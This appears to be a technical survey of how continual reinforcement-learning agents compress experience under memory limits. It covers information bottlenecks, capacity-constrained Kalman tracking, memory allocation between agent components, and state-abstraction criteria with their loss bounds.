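# Compression in continual reinforcement learning: information bottlenecks, subgoals and state abstractions for long streams

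## Streams, memory limits and what it means to compress

Compression in continual reinforcement learning means replacing an agent's full record of experience with something smaller that the agent can still act on. Compression is necessary because an agent that runs for months receives a new observation at every step, while its hardware stays the same size. Eventually it has to discard, or at least ignore, some of what it has seen.

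Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from reward. At each time step the agent takes an action and receives an observation and a numerical reward. Its policy is its rule for choosing actions. In the textbook setting the agent observes the state of the environment, a description so complete that nothing earlier would help predict what comes next. The value of a state under a policy is the total reward the agent can expect from there on, usually with later rewards counting for less. A reward k steps away is multiplied by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 percent of its size. In a large world the agent rarely sees the state. It sees a stream of partial observations and can base its choices only on its history, which is everything it has observed and done so far.

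### Learning that never finishes

Much of reinforcement learning research treats learning as a search for a good policy, after which the agent can stop learning, as it could once it had mastered Go. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) defines a reinforcement learning problem as continual if the best agents never stop learning.

The formal definition starts from a "basis", a set of fixed behaviours that a designer can represent, such as every possible setting of the weights in one neural network. An agent learns by switching among members of the basis as its history grows. It reaches the basis if, after some possible history, it behaves like a single member forever. The problem is continual, relative to that basis, when no optimal agent reaches the basis.

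Their illustration is a grid world with ten hidden versions, which differ in walls and rewards. At every step the world has a 0.001 chance of changing version, and the agent cannot see which one is active. They ran Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a running estimate of how much reward each action will lead to, with either a constant step size of 0.1 or one that shrinks to zero. Over 250 runs, the agent with the constant step size earned more reward. As they say, this is unsurprising, because each version has its own best policy and an agent that has settled on one will be wrong after the next change.

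One can object that the definition depends on an arbitrary choice of basis. Abel and colleagues prove that the same problem may stop being continual under a different basis, but they reply that the choice is not free in practice, because computers and budgets limit which networks anyone can build. That seems fair, but it makes the definition depend largely on resource limits. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning*, a review by Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues (2020), focuses on the environment instead and classifies problems by what changes over time and what drives the change. The two views lead to different classifications of a world that never changes but is too big for the agent to represent.

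Kumar, Marklund and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, make the resource limit part of the objective. The agent should maximise its long-run average reward,

lim inf (T → ∞) of E[ (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T) / T ],

subject to a limit on computation per time step. They prefer the average to a discounted sum because it emphasises the long run. Under this objective remembering has no worth of its own. Skill at an old task that will never return earns nothing, so losing it is no catastrophe, and even useful knowledge can go if the agent relearns it fast enough. Their example is a software engineer who forgets a programming language and picks it up again for a year-long project. They also observe that a world with fixed rules can look as if it were changing to an agent that cannot hold enough information about it, which covers the case where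 the two earlier views disagree.

An agent under such a limit cannot reprocess its whole history at every step. It has to carry forward an agent state, which it computes from the previous agent state, the latest action and the latest observation. This state must contain everything from the past that the agent will later use. It includes the network weights and any replay buffer, which stores past experience so the agent can train on it again.

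Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, object that a limit on information is hard to measure or enforce outside simple cases, and that a limit imposed by hand works against the gains from scaling agents up. They propose treating the agent as part of the environment, which is then always larger than the agent. The objection about measurement matters here because researchers rarely count bits in experiments with realistic agents. They usually count bytes, tokens, memory slots or weights, and two agents with the same memory in one of these units can differ widely in another.

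### Storage, reading and computation

When people discuss an agent's memory, they tend to conflate three limits: how much it can store, how much of that it can read when choosing its next action, and how much it can compute per step. The part it can read at that point is its working context.

*Remember Less, Adapt Longer* (2026) reports memory sizes for agents that adapt to a task by reading their recent experience. After 4,000 steps, a Transformer that keeps every past record holds 24.58 MB, a design with a fixed-size summary holds 249.9 KB, and a GRU, a simple recurrent network, holds 3.1 KB. All three are easy to store, but the Transformer's memory grows by about 6 KB a step and would reach about 6 GB after a million steps. Because the Transformer has to attend to all of it for every decision, reading and computation become a problem long before storage does.

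A limit on an agent's computation does not necessarily limit the information it holds. Kumar and colleagues point out that an agent could keep its entire history and look up only a few records, perhaps at random, before each action. In common designs, however, limiting computation does limit information. A network that trains once on each observation and then discards it does work in proportion to its number of weights, so a limit on operations restricts the number of weights and therefore how much the network can retain. In practice, large networks retain far less than their weights could encode.

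Even a history that fits into the working context may be too long for a model to use well. In *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering*, Guo and Guo (2026) gave language models a log of permissions granted, withdrawn and restored, and asked whether a certain service was currently allowed to act. The log always contained enough information to answer. Qwen2.5-14B, an open model of 14 billion parameters, had a balanced accuracy of 0.83 after 8 events and 0.48 after 256, where guessing gives 0.5. gpt-oss-120b, a reasoning model of 120 billion parameters, still scored 0.95 at 256 events and fell to 0.87 at 1,024, while the same model scored 0.99 when given a list of the current permissions instead of the log. So there is a limit on how long a log a model can read accurately, separate from the limit on how much fits into its context, and it is higher for stronger models. Guo and Guo measured this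 limit in the models they tested, and did not prove that a model cannot replay a complete log exactly.

*Remember the Decision, Not the Description* (2026) presents a theory of memory for language-model agents that limits the number of memory states available when an agent makes a decision, but not the amount of offline storage. This differs from running out of disk space, because the agent may still be able to recover material it has left out of its working context.

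### Choosing before and after the need is known

An agent selects information both when it writes to memory and when it reads from it. According to *Recall What Is Missing* (2026), writing determines what the agent retains, and reading determines which stored items it uses for the current answer. The agent knows what it is trying to do when it reads, but often not when it writes.

*EMBER* (Li, Banerjee and Che, 2026) measured how much this ignorance lowers performance. Its agents read through long conversation histories, kept at most 8,192 tokens of verbatim excerpts, and only then received a question. The score is F1, which measures the overlap between the agent's answer and the correct one from 0 to 1.

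| How the agent got its evidence | Source text available | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Search of the full log after the question (TierMem) | everything | 0.4541 |
| Excerpts packed using labels that mark the needed evidence | 8,192 tokens | 0.4499 |
| EMBER, a writer trained to choose before the question | 8,192 tokens | 0.3017 |
| Best other method that chose before the question | 8,192 tokens | 0.1765 |

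With the right excerpts in it, the small memory did about as well as the full log, so the budget itself caused very little of the loss. Nearly all of it came from choosing excerpts without knowing the question. Another comparison in the same experiment also suggests that access to the question matters. MemAgent, a system that rewrites its memory as it reads, scored 0.4633 when it had access to the question while writing and 0.1311 in a version that did not. That version also had to work within the 8,192-token budget, so the drop is not due only to the missing question.

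Choosing what to keep before seeing the query need not hurt performance if the agent knows what kind of question will come. In the permissions task, the rules were fixed and known. Guo and Guo built a memory in which a model parsed each log line as it arrived and ordinary code updated a table of current permissions. At 256 events, on the first of their two test domains, this memory did as well as a retriever that kept the whole log and picked out the relevant lines after seeing the query. The conversation histories in EMBER had no such rules, which is closer to the situation of a lifelong agent whose tasks keep changing.

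### Rate, distortion and relevance

Information theory provides units for these losses. The mutual information between two variables is the number of bits by which knowing one reduces, on average, the uncertainty about the other. For a source X, such as a history, and a compressed version M it is

I(X; M) = Σ p(x, m) log₂ [ p(x, m) / ( p(x) p(m) ) ],

where the sum runs over all pairs of a source value x and a compressed value m. It is zero if M is unrelated to X. If M determines X completely, it equals the entropy of X, which is the average number of bits it takes to specify X.

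The rate of a compression scheme is this quantity, the information M keeps about X. Its distortion is the average loss from having M in place of X,

Σ p(x, m) d(x, m),

where d(x, m) is the cost of holding m when the truth was x. Rate and distortion pull against each other, and the rate–distortion function R(D) gives the lowest rate at which the average loss stays at or below D. Lossless storage lets the agent recover the original exactly. Lossy storage gives some of it up for good.

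The formulas don't specify d, and choosing it is the hard part for an agent. If d is the squared error on pixels, every pixel matters. *Remember the Decision, Not the Description* defines d as lost reward, which is the value of the best action given the full history minus the value of the action the agent picks from its compressed memory. Two histories can then share a memory without losing reward whenever the same action is best after both, no matter how different they are.

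Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, start from the difficulty that the right distortion measure is rarely available. In its place they use a second variable, Y, which stands for whatever is relevant, and they look for the M that minimises

I(M; X) − β I(M; Y).

The first term penalizes each bit of information that M keeps about the source, and the second rewards each bit that M carries about Y, with weight β. At β = 0, the best M maps everything to a single value, and as β grows, the best M becomes arbitrarily detailed. This objective is called the information bottleneck. It is unrelated to bottleneck states, such as doorways, through which many routes pass.

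"The Information Bottleneck Method" uses speech as its example. A transcript takes orders of magnitude fewer bits than the sound wave X, and it loses no relevant information if Y, the variable to be preserved, is the words. If Y is the speaker's identity, the transcript is the wrong code. The choice of Y determines what the code should keep, and the method takes both Y and its joint distribution with X as given. An agent in an endless stream has to estimate that distribution as it goes, and it may not know which Y it will need.

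### One bit out of 800

In a small example, an agent enters a corridor and sees an image containing a cue, left or right with equal probability. After 99 more corridor images, it reaches a junction and must turn the way the cue pointed, for a reward of +1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong. At 8 bits an image, its history is 100 × 8 = 800 bits long. To turn correctly, it needs only one bit for the cue, plus its position in the corridor. If it can't see its position, it can count the images using seven more bits.

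Let X be the history and Y the correct turn, and suppose that the image bits are random and the corridor images are unrelated to the cue. Lower scores on the bottleneck objective are better. An agent that keeps nothing scores 0, and its expected reward is 0. An agent that keeps only the cue scores 1 − β and always earns a reward of 1. An agent that keeps everything also earns 1, but it scores 800 − β. The one-bit memory is therefore best when β exceeds 1, and the full history is never best. A memory can also carry less than one bit. If it gets the cue wrong 11 percent of the time, it carries about half a bit, and the expected reward is 0.78.

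Suppose a later task requires the agent to report the fortieth corridor image. With its one-bit memory, the agent can only guess among the 256 possible images, so its chance of being right is 1 in 256. It would answer a yes-or-no question about a single bit of that image correctly half the time. A theorem of Kumar and colleagues gives the loss in general. When predictions are scored by the logarithm of the probability given to the true outcome, using the agent state U in place of the history H adds an unavoidable error of I(Y; H | U), the information about the outcome Y that H contains and U lacks. This is zero for the turn and 8 bits for the fortieth image. To answer any question about any corridor image, an agent would have to store 792 bits of image data. Real images are far more predictable than random ones and real questions cluster, so the loss is seldom this extreme, but a better encoder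 still cannot recover information that the agent did not store.

Researchers call this corridor the T-maze. In the version in *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (2023), the agent can only walk forward until the junction, so the task tests memory over the whole episode while a single action decides the reward. In *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) calculated the minimum memory that such mazes require. For a two-way cue, it is one bit throughout the corridor, regardless of length, in corridors of up to 80 steps.

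Getting a network to find that bit is harder. They trained policies with a memory of 16 discrete codes to imitate an expert, with eight training runs for each setting. With plain training, seven of the eight runs kept a one-bit cue through a 20-step corridor, and three did through a 40-step one. With a two-bit cue, only one run succeeded in the shorter corridor and none in the longer one. On an established 50-step version of the maze, an ordinary GRU with a state of 128 continuous numbers succeeded in all eight runs, and the compact memory in none. Extra training on predicting the expert's future actions raised the compact memory's successes to five. These policies learned by imitation, not from reward, and the two networks differ in more than size. Still, the results are a reason not to treat the theoretical minimum as a design target, because a memory with just enough capacity can be much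 harder to train than a larger one.

The same experiments include the "memory chain", a task similar to the late question about the corridor image. The agent sees up to three bits at the start and finds out only at the end which one it must repeat, so it has to remember all of them until the query appears and only one afterwards. With two or three bits and a delay of 100 steps, none of 32 runs succeeded.

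In some streams, an agent benefits from forgetting. *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses an "Endless T-Maze", a chain of corridors in which each new cue makes the previous one invalid. The history grows with every corridor, but the agent needs only one bit of memory to choose its turns if it overwrites the old cue each time. An agent that kept every cue would still have to work out which one applies.

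The agent could compress its experience of the corridor in several ways. It could spend fewer bits on each image, as a predictor with a fixed bit budget must. This is the only method here that keeps any information from an image in the middle of the corridor, such as the fortieth. The agent could also merge states, treating all corridor positions with the same cue as one. It could plan around the subgoal of reaching the junction and ignore the steps in between. If it stores experience for later training, it could keep the first image and drop the other 99. A language-model agent could write itself a summary, "turn left at the end", and continue from that.

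## A predictor that may keep only a fixed number of bits

For most streams, nobody can calculate how much an agent loses for each bit it fails to keep. In *Capacity-Constrained Continual Learning*, Wen, Precup and colleagues (2025) solve a problem simple enough to have an exact answer. Their agent tracks a hidden quantity that drifts at random, as an operator with a poor thermometer tracks the temperature of a furnace. At each step it receives one noisy reading and guesses the current value, and its loss is the squared error of that guess.

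With a single hidden quantity θ and a reading y, the world follows

θₜ₊₁ = aθₜ + wₜ and yₜ = θₜ + vₜ,

where w and v are independent Gaussian noise with mean zero. The number a, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly θ returns to zero after a disturbance. In the example below a is 0.95 and both noises have variance 1, so half of any disturbance has died away after about 14 steps.

The agent must base its guess on its agent state sₜ alone. The constraint is I(sₜ; Hₜ) ≤ B, where the history Hₜ includes the latest reading. B therefore caps the rate, and the squared error is the distortion. This is harder than ordinary lossy coding because a normal encoder can look at the whole source, whereas this agent must update its state after discarding most of the history.

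### The best estimate without a limit

If B is infinite, the best method is the Kalman filter, a standard tool of control engineering. It keeps an estimate z and corrects it after each reading:

zₜ₊₁ = azₜ + L(yₜ₊₁ − azₜ).

The filter first predicts the next value as azₜ, then moves that prediction a fraction L of the way towards the reading. The result is the average value of θ given the entire history, and no other guess has a lower expected squared error.

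Let M be that error in the long run (a variance here, no longer a compressed memory). Between two readings, the drift raises the error from M to P = a²M + 1. The next reading brings it down to P/(P + 1), which must equal M again. Solving the two equations for a = 0.95 gives P = 1.548 and M = 0.608. With unit noise in the readings, L has the same value as M, so the filter becomes

zₜ₊₁ = 0.373zₜ + 0.608yₜ₊₁.

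An agent that runs this filter carries forward only one number, z, but z is a real number, so storing it exactly would take infinitely many bits.

### What each bit buys

Wen and colleagues next ask how to store z badly in the best possible way. The total error splits into two parts,

E(θ − s)² = E(θ − z)² + E(z − s)² = M + D,

because the filter's own error θ − z has nothing to do with anything in the history. M is out of the agent's control, so it only has to minimise D, the error from coding z.

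How large D must be depends on how much z varies. In the long run θ has variance Σ = 1/(1 − a²) = 10.26. The filter leaves M of this unexplained, so z has variance Σ − M = 9.65. If B is in nats, the natural-logarithm unit (one bit is 0.693 nats), the entropy of z is ½ ln(Σ − M) plus a constant. Once s is known, the uncertainty that remains about z is at most ½ ln D plus the same constant, since a Gaussian error is the most uncertain error of a given mean square. The difference between the two is information that s has to carry, so

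B ≥ ½ ln(Σ − M) − ½ ln D, and therefore D ≥ exp(−2B)(Σ − M).

A simple code reaches this bound. The agent stores s = Fz + ε, where F = 1 − exp(−2B) and ε is random noise of variance F exp(−2B)(Σ − M). The noise stands in for the rounding that a real memory would do. The factor F shrinks the estimate towards zero, the long-run average, which is sensible for an agent with only a vague idea of z. Its coding error is

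(1 − F)²(Σ − M) + F exp(−2B)(Σ − M) = exp(−2B)(Σ − M),

exactly the lower bound, and the total loss is

M + exp(−2B)(Σ − M).

Each extra bit divides the avoidable part of the loss by four.

| Capacity | Loss at a = 0.95 |
|---|---|
| 0 bits | 10.26 |
| 1 bit | 3.02 |
| 2 bits | 1.21 |
| 3 bits | 0.76 |
| no limit | 0.61 |

The losses in this table reflect the value of both knowing the latest reading and remembering earlier ones, because the budget covers both. An agent with zero bits can't use even the latest reading, so it always guesses zero. If the latest reading didn't count against the budget, an agent that remembered nothing earlier would have a loss of 0.91, which is lower than the loss with two bits. In this example, most of the benefit of capacity therefore comes from knowing the present precisely, and remembering the past only reduces the loss from 0.91 to 0.61. With ten times as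 much noise in the readings, remembering the past matters much more, reducing the loss from 5.06 to 2.41.

Tottori and Kobayashi (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Resource-Induced Phase Transitions in Estimation Strategies*, study a similar tracker that can use the current reading without penalty, but whose memory is noisy and takes effort to update. The curve is then no longer smooth, because the best strategy jumps from ignoring memory entirely to using it at some weight on estimation errors between 100 and 1,000. Memory is also worth using only when sensor noise is moderate, since a good sensor makes it unnecessary and a very bad one supplies little worth storing.

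### Updating the code without the old history

The code above starts from z, which the agent no longer has. It has only s, which already contains noise. If it puts s through the Kalman update, it also carries a part of the old noise forward. In the example with one bit, F is 0.75 and the noise in s has variance 1.81. The update multiplies the old state by 0.373, so the inherited noise has variance 0.373² × 1.81 = 0.25. The optimal code for the next step allows 1.81. The agent can therefore add fresh noise of variance 1.56 and end up with exactly the code it would have made from the full history:

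sₜ₊₁ = 0.373sₜ + 0.75 × 0.608yₜ₊₁ + fresh noise.

Wen and colleagues prove that with a single quantity and a positive capacity, the inherited noise never exceeds the allowance. If it did, the agent could not correct the excess, because it cannot remove noise without the old readings. Updating step by step therefore works as well as recoding the whole history each time.

With several hidden quantities, an agent can reach the loss given by the formula in the long run if two conditions hold. The optimal code may give some directions (combinations of the quantities) no bits at all, so the next estimate of the directions it keeps must not depend on those it dropped. The noise inherited in the kept directions must also stay within what the next code allows. Both conditions always hold when the quantities drift and produce readings independently of one another, but they can fail when the quantities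 interact. The formula is then still a lower bound on the loss, because an encoder with the full history can do at least as well as one without it, but an agent may be unable to reach that bound. Wen and colleagues leave open whether the conditions are also necessary in the general version of the theorem.

### Dividing the capacity

A lifelong agent that tracks many independent quantities with one memory must divide its capacity B into shares B₁, B₂, … that minimise the sum of exp(−2Bᵢ)(Σᵢ − Mᵢ). A small increase in Bᵢ reduces the corresponding term in proportion to its current size, so the agent should always give the next small amount of capacity to the quantity with the largest remaining avoidable loss. Once two quantities have the same avoidable loss, they share any further capacity equally.

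In one experiment, the quantities differ only in how slowly they drift, with a = 0.99, 0.95 and 0.9, so disturbances halve in about 69, 14 and 7 steps. With all noises at variance 1, the avoidable losses Σ − M are 49.64, 9.65 and 4.67. The slowest quantity has the largest avoidable loss because it wanders furthest from its average. It gets the entire bit budget until that loss falls to 9.65, which takes ½ log₂(49.64/9.65) = 1.18 bits. It then shares further bits with the middle quantity until both losses fall to 4.67, at a total of 2.23 bits. The fastest quantity gets bits only beyond that total.

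| Total bits | Share of a = 0.99 | Share of a = 0.95 | Share of a = 0.9 | Total loss | Loss with equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 65.77 | 65.77 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 28.54 | 42.11 |
| 2 | 1.59 | 0.41 | 0 | 17.43 | 27.20 |
| 3 | 1.96 | 0.78 | 0.26 | 11.63 | 17.81 |
| 6 | 2.96 | 1.78 | 1.26 | 4.27 | 5.82 |

The formula gives these figures for one quantity of each kind. The experiment has 100 of each, which moves the two thresholds to about 118 and 223 bits.

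Another of their experiments shows that the best use of memory depends on how clearly the agent sees each quantity, as well as how slowly the quantity changes. All the quantities drift alike, at a = 0.95, but the agent sees some more clearly than others. Even with unlimited memory, its error is 0.09 on the clearest kind and 6.99 on the least clear. The least clear kind is nevertheless the last to be given memory, and with one quantity of each kind it gets none until the budget reaches about 1.45 bits. This is because the readings of it contain little that would reduce the agent's error, so there is little to store.

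Wen and colleagues also tested interacting quantities by combining 100 pairs, in which one member influences the other, with 100 single quantities. The pairs always received more than twice as much capacity as the single quantities, and the ratio grew as the budget shrank. At the smallest budgets the update conditions failed, and the best way to divide capacity there remains unknown.

### What the solution assumes

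The agent knows the rules of its world from the start, including *a* and the size of both noises, and this knowledge doesn't count toward its bit limit. This is a large advantage, because an agent in a new environment would have to estimate these numbers from the same stream and store the estimates. Kumar and colleagues concede that, for a similar tracker, even learning how far to move after each reading would use up capacity.

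The agent also has to know which errors matter. The solution extends to a weighted loss, and the weights can reverse the order in which quantities receive bits. If errors in the fastest quantity were weighted eleven times as heavily as errors in the others, that quantity would get the first bits instead of the slowest one. For a lifelong agent the weights depend on future tasks, so it again has to choose what to keep before it knows what it will need.

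The agent here only predicts, and its guesses don't change what it sees next. In classical linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control, an engineer can design the estimator first and the controller afterwards. According to *Minimum-Information LQG Control* (2016), this still works when sensing is limited, provided memory is unbounded. When memory is limited, the two designs depend on each other, as Tottori and Kobayashi (2022) found in *Memory-Limited Partially Observable Stochastic Control and its Mean-Field Control Approach*. Attaching a controller to the optimal predictor therefore won't necessarily make the best use of the bits.

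A limit on mutual information constrains an average, whereas a memory chip has a fixed size. Wen and colleagues argue that the two limits nearly coincide at large scale, which is plausible for their 300 quantities coded together, but they differ for a single quantity. In the running example, a memory with exactly two possible contents can at best record whether z is above or below zero, and its loss is at least 4.11, compared with the 3.02 that the formula gives for one bit.

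### Acting agents with 500 units of memory

No comparable formula exists for agents that learn to act with neural networks or search. In *Memory Allocation in Resource-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Tamborski and Abel (2025) instead test different ways of dividing 500 "units" of memory between an agent's components.

Their first agent plans with Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many action sequences in a model of the world and grows a tree of the states they lead to. Each node of the tree takes one unit of memory, and so does each remembered transition (a state, an action, the reward and the next state). The agent sees a set of recorded transitions once, keeps a random selection, estimates the model from these and plans once at the start. The world is a corridor with four goals worth 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The better goals are further away, and every step carries a penalty of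 0.01. The best possible return is 0.65, and an agent that never reaches a goal ends with −1.

Averaged over 20 runs, returns rose and then fell as the plan's share grew, peaking when the plan and the transitions each had about 250 units. If the tree was too small, the agent could not plan as far as a goal, and if it was too large, too few transitions were left for the agent to know what its actions would do. When the recordings contained only routes to the goals, performance was flat across a broad range of splits. Mixing in random transitions removed this plateau, because the selected transitions might then not include a complete route.

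The even split is probably not a general rule. The agent chose at random which transitions to keep. An agent that recognised useful transitions would need fewer and could leave more units for planning. A transition also contains two states while a tree node contains only one, so an even split in units is not an even split in bits.

The second experiment is closer to lifelong learning. Anand and Precup (2023), in *Prediction and Control in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, had split an agent's estimate of future reward into the sum of two networks. The transient network learns quickly from each new step and regularly loses part of what it has learned. The permanent network changes slowly and absorbs what the two have learned together. They prove that, in a simple setting, the permanent network converges to the average of the values over all tasks, which is the starting guess with the lowest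 expected squared error on the next task. With half of the parameters in each network, their agent beat a single network of about the same total size.

Tamborski and Abel asked whether an even split is still right when memory is limited. They used the same test world, Jelly Bean World, an endless grid in which the agent collects coloured items. Green items are always worth 0.1. Red and blue items are worth −1 and 2, and these values swap every 150,000 steps. The 500 units consisted of 448 hidden units in the networks and a replay buffer of 52 transitions.

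| Design | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| 500 units, half of the hidden units permanent | 0.2 |
| 500 units, 10 percent of the hidden units permanent | 0.3 |
| Original larger network and buffer, any split | about 0.3 |

The results are averages over 30 runs. The small agent generally earned less reward as the permanent share of its memory grew. A permanent share of 10 percent did slightly better than none, but the confidence intervals mostly overlap, so the experiment is only weak evidence that the small agent needed a permanent network. The split made no difference in the larger agent, so it mattered only when memory was scarce. With a good split, the small agent earned nearly as much reward as the large one.

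This result differs from the tracking problem, where the slowest quantity came first. The way the rewards swap probably explains the difference. Averaged over both phases, red and blue items are each worth 0.5, so a network that learns the average gives the agent no basis for choosing which colour to collect. The slow component removes little of the loss here, whereas the slow quantity accounted for most of it in the tracking problem. Tamborski and Abel tested only this world, and one whose tasks had more in common might well favour a larger permanent share.

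*Permanent and Transient Representations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Anand and Precup, 2026) gives a further reason for keeping the permanent part small. In a chain of 20 states, the true values were the sum of a pattern common to all tasks and a second pattern whose strength changed from task to task. When the permanent part could represent both patterns, it kept shifting towards whichever task had just ended. When it could represent only the common one, it settled on the right values after a single task. The restriction helped because it kept the permanent part from storing details that would soon be out of date.

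The version for larger problems pairs a permanent neural network with a transient table of fixed size, which groups similar observations and overwrites the least recently used entries. In Craftax-Classic, a survival game with 22 achievements, the pair reached a return of 15 within 150 million steps, while a strong single-network method needed over 200 million. The table on its own lacked the capacity for long-term learning, and a version with neural networks for both parts also did poorly. Performance here depended on the kind of memory each part had, which a percentage split does not show.

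In all these experiments, the designers fixed the division in advance. *Dynamic allocation of limited memory resources in reinforcement learning* (Patel, Acerbi and Pouget, 2020) derives an algorithm that learns the division, giving more precision to memories that affect total reward more. On the paper's tasks, the algorithm learned faster when it started with a larger budget than it eventually needed.

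## Merging states for a whole stream of tasks

Wen and colleagues' tracker saved bits by storing its estimates less precisely. An agent can also save capacity by treating different states as one. A state abstraction is a mapping φ from states to a smaller number of abstract states. The agent learns one action, or one set of values, for each abstract state. If the tasks in a long stream share the same irrelevant details, the agent could work out φ once and learn every later task faster. The danger is that a later task may depend on a difference between states that φ has erased.

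### When two states count as the same

Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, put earlier researchers' criteria for merging in order of strictness. (MDPs, or Markov decision processes, are the textbook setting in which the agent observes the full state.) Under the strictest criterion, two states must have the same rewards and the same transitions:

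R(s₁, a) = R(s₂, a) and Σ T(s′ | s₁, a) = Σ T(s′ | s₂, a),

for every action a. R is the expected reward and T the probability of reaching s′ next. Each sum runs over the states in one abstract state, and the two sums must agree for every abstract state. Two states may therefore lead to different places, as long as the agent has merged those places too. Researchers call this kind of equivalence a bisimulation.

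A looser criterion merges two states if their optimal action values, Q*(s, a), agree for every action. Q*(s, a) is the expected discounted reward if the agent takes action a in state s and acts optimally from then on. The loosest criterion requires only that the same action be best in both states. Li, Walsh and Littman also place a criterion between these two, which requires the same best action with the same value. They place another just after bisimulation in strictness, which requires equal action values under every policy. Each criterion permits all the merges that the stricter ones permit.

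A small grid shows the differences. It has two lanes of three cells each, and the agent can step left, right, up or down. Walls block movement. Stepping right from the last cell of either lane ends the episode with a reward of 1. A thorn hedge sits above the last cell of the top lane, and stepping up into it gives a reward of −1 and leaves the agent in place. A lamp goes on or off at random at every step and affects nothing. The six cells and two lamp settings make 12 states. The discount factor is 0.9.

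Bisimulation removes only the lamp. It keeps the last cells of the two lanes separate because only one is next to the hedge. The middle cells then stay separate because a step right from them leads to different states, and the first cells stay separate for the same reason. Requiring only that optimal action values match merges more states, because an agent that acts optimally never touches the hedge. From either middle cell, a step right is worth 0.9, a step up or down 0.81 and a step left 0.729, so the two middle cells merge, as do the two first cells. If only the best action and its value must match, the last cells merge too. If only the best action must match, the whole grid becomes one state with the rule "go right".

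Suppose the agent keeps its abstraction when the task changes. The table shows whether a fixed rule over the abstract states can still be optimal from every starting cell.

| What must agree | Abstract states | Hedge now pays 1 per step into it | Top exit closes | Only exit is now left of the top lane | Exit pays only when the lamp is on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything (no merging) | 12 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
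| Rewards and transitions | 6 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| All optimal action values | 4 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Best action and its value | 3 | yes | no | no | no |
| Best action only | 1 | no | no | no | no |

When the top exit closes, for example, the agent must step down from the last cell of the top lane and right from the last cell of the bottom lane. An agent that has merged the two cells follows the same rule in both and gets stuck in one.

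Merging states by best action alone can fail even if the task stays the same. Walsh, Li and Littman, in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, describe a grid in which this criterion keeps only the agent's horizontal position, and planning on the merged states gives a bad policy. Planning with any of the other four criteria preserves an optimal policy. However, when states are merged by best action and value, Q-learning may never settle on fixed values, although the policy it arrives at is still optimal.

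Merging states can also create a need for memory. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Vereecken, Dickens and Russo, 2026; completed in 2021) gives an example in which one action leads from a first state to state 2a and another leads to state 2b. If the agent merges 2a and 2b, the same next action can lead to two different places, depending on which action the agent took before. To predict the result, the agent would have to remember its previous action, which it didn't need to do before the merge.

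### What approximate merging can cost

In large worlds, few states agree exactly. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, therefore let an agent merge states whose optimal action values differ by at most ε for every action. With rewards between 0 and 1, they prove that the agent loses at most

2ε / (1 − γ)²

of value from any state, if it follows the best policy for the merged world.

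One factor of 1/(1 − γ) comes from errors in the values and the other from repeated mistakes. Averaging over merged states shifts each action value by at most ε/(1 − γ). The agent may then prefer a worse action to the best one, but only if their values differ by at most 2ε/(1 − γ). It can make such a mistake at every step, and the discounted sum of these losses gives the bound.

If ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the bound allows a loss of 2 out of a maximum return of 10. At γ = 0.99, the maximum is 100 and the bound is 200, so it guarantees nothing. Limiting the loss to a fifth of the maximum again would require ε = 0.001. Because the values now range up to 100 instead of 10, states would have to agree a hundred times more closely relative to that range. This is a serious limitation for lifelong agents, which usually need a discount factor close to 1.

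The bound describes the worst case, and actual losses can be much smaller. Abel (2020), in the doctoral thesis *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, reports tests on several small worlds. In Taxi, where the agent picks up and delivers a passenger, merging caused no loss until ε reached about 0.025, after which performance collapsed. Abel attributes this to the agent receiving no reward once it lacks a detail it needs to finish the delivery. In randomly generated worlds of 100 states, no two states had identical action values, so exact merging left all of them separate. Performance there fell gradually as ε grew, because many policies were nearly as good as the best one.

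### One abstraction for a distribution of tasks

Abel, Arumugam and colleagues (2018), in *State Abstractions for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning*, extended this approach from one task to many. In their setting, the states and actions stay the same, while the rewards and transitions change from task to task. Each task comes from a fixed distribution, and the agent works on it for a set number of steps before getting another. Abel and colleagues wanted an abstraction that the agent could compute efficiently from the tasks it had solved and use on new ones.

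The first obstacle is that "within ε" is not transitive. Suppose three states have values of 0.02, 0.09 and 0.16 for some action, and ε is 0.1. The first can merge with the second, and the second with the third, but the first and third are too far apart. The agent has to choose between the merges, and finding the choice that leaves the fewest abstract states is NP-hard.

A transitive abstraction avoids the problem by sorting values into buckets of width d. The agent merges two states if

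⌈Q*(s₁, a) / d⌉ = ⌈Q*(s₂, a) / d⌉

for every action, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With d = 0.1, the first two states in the example share a bucket and the third falls in the next. One comparison for each pair of states is enough to find the smallest abstraction of this type, and the bound on lost value is the same as before, with d in place of ε. The drawback is that two nearly equal values can lie on opposite sides of a bucket's edge. This can split a group once for each action, so with four actions the abstraction may have up to 2⁴ = 16 times as many abstract states as the best one without buckets.

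To build a PAC ("probably approximately correct") abstraction, the agent solves a sample of tasks and merges two states if they met the criterion in at least a fraction 1 − δ of those tasks. After the agent solves ln(2/δ)/ε² tasks, the estimated fraction for any one pair is within ε of the true one with probability 1 − δ. This ε is a sampling error, separate from the tolerance for merging. The experiments used 0.1 for both δ and ε, which requires 300 solved tasks.

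If the criterion loses at most τ within a single task, the proof in Abel's thesis puts the expected loss over the distribution at no more than

(1 − 3δ)τ + 3δV_max,

where V_max is the largest possible value. At δ = 0.1, the second term alone is 30 percent of the maximum.

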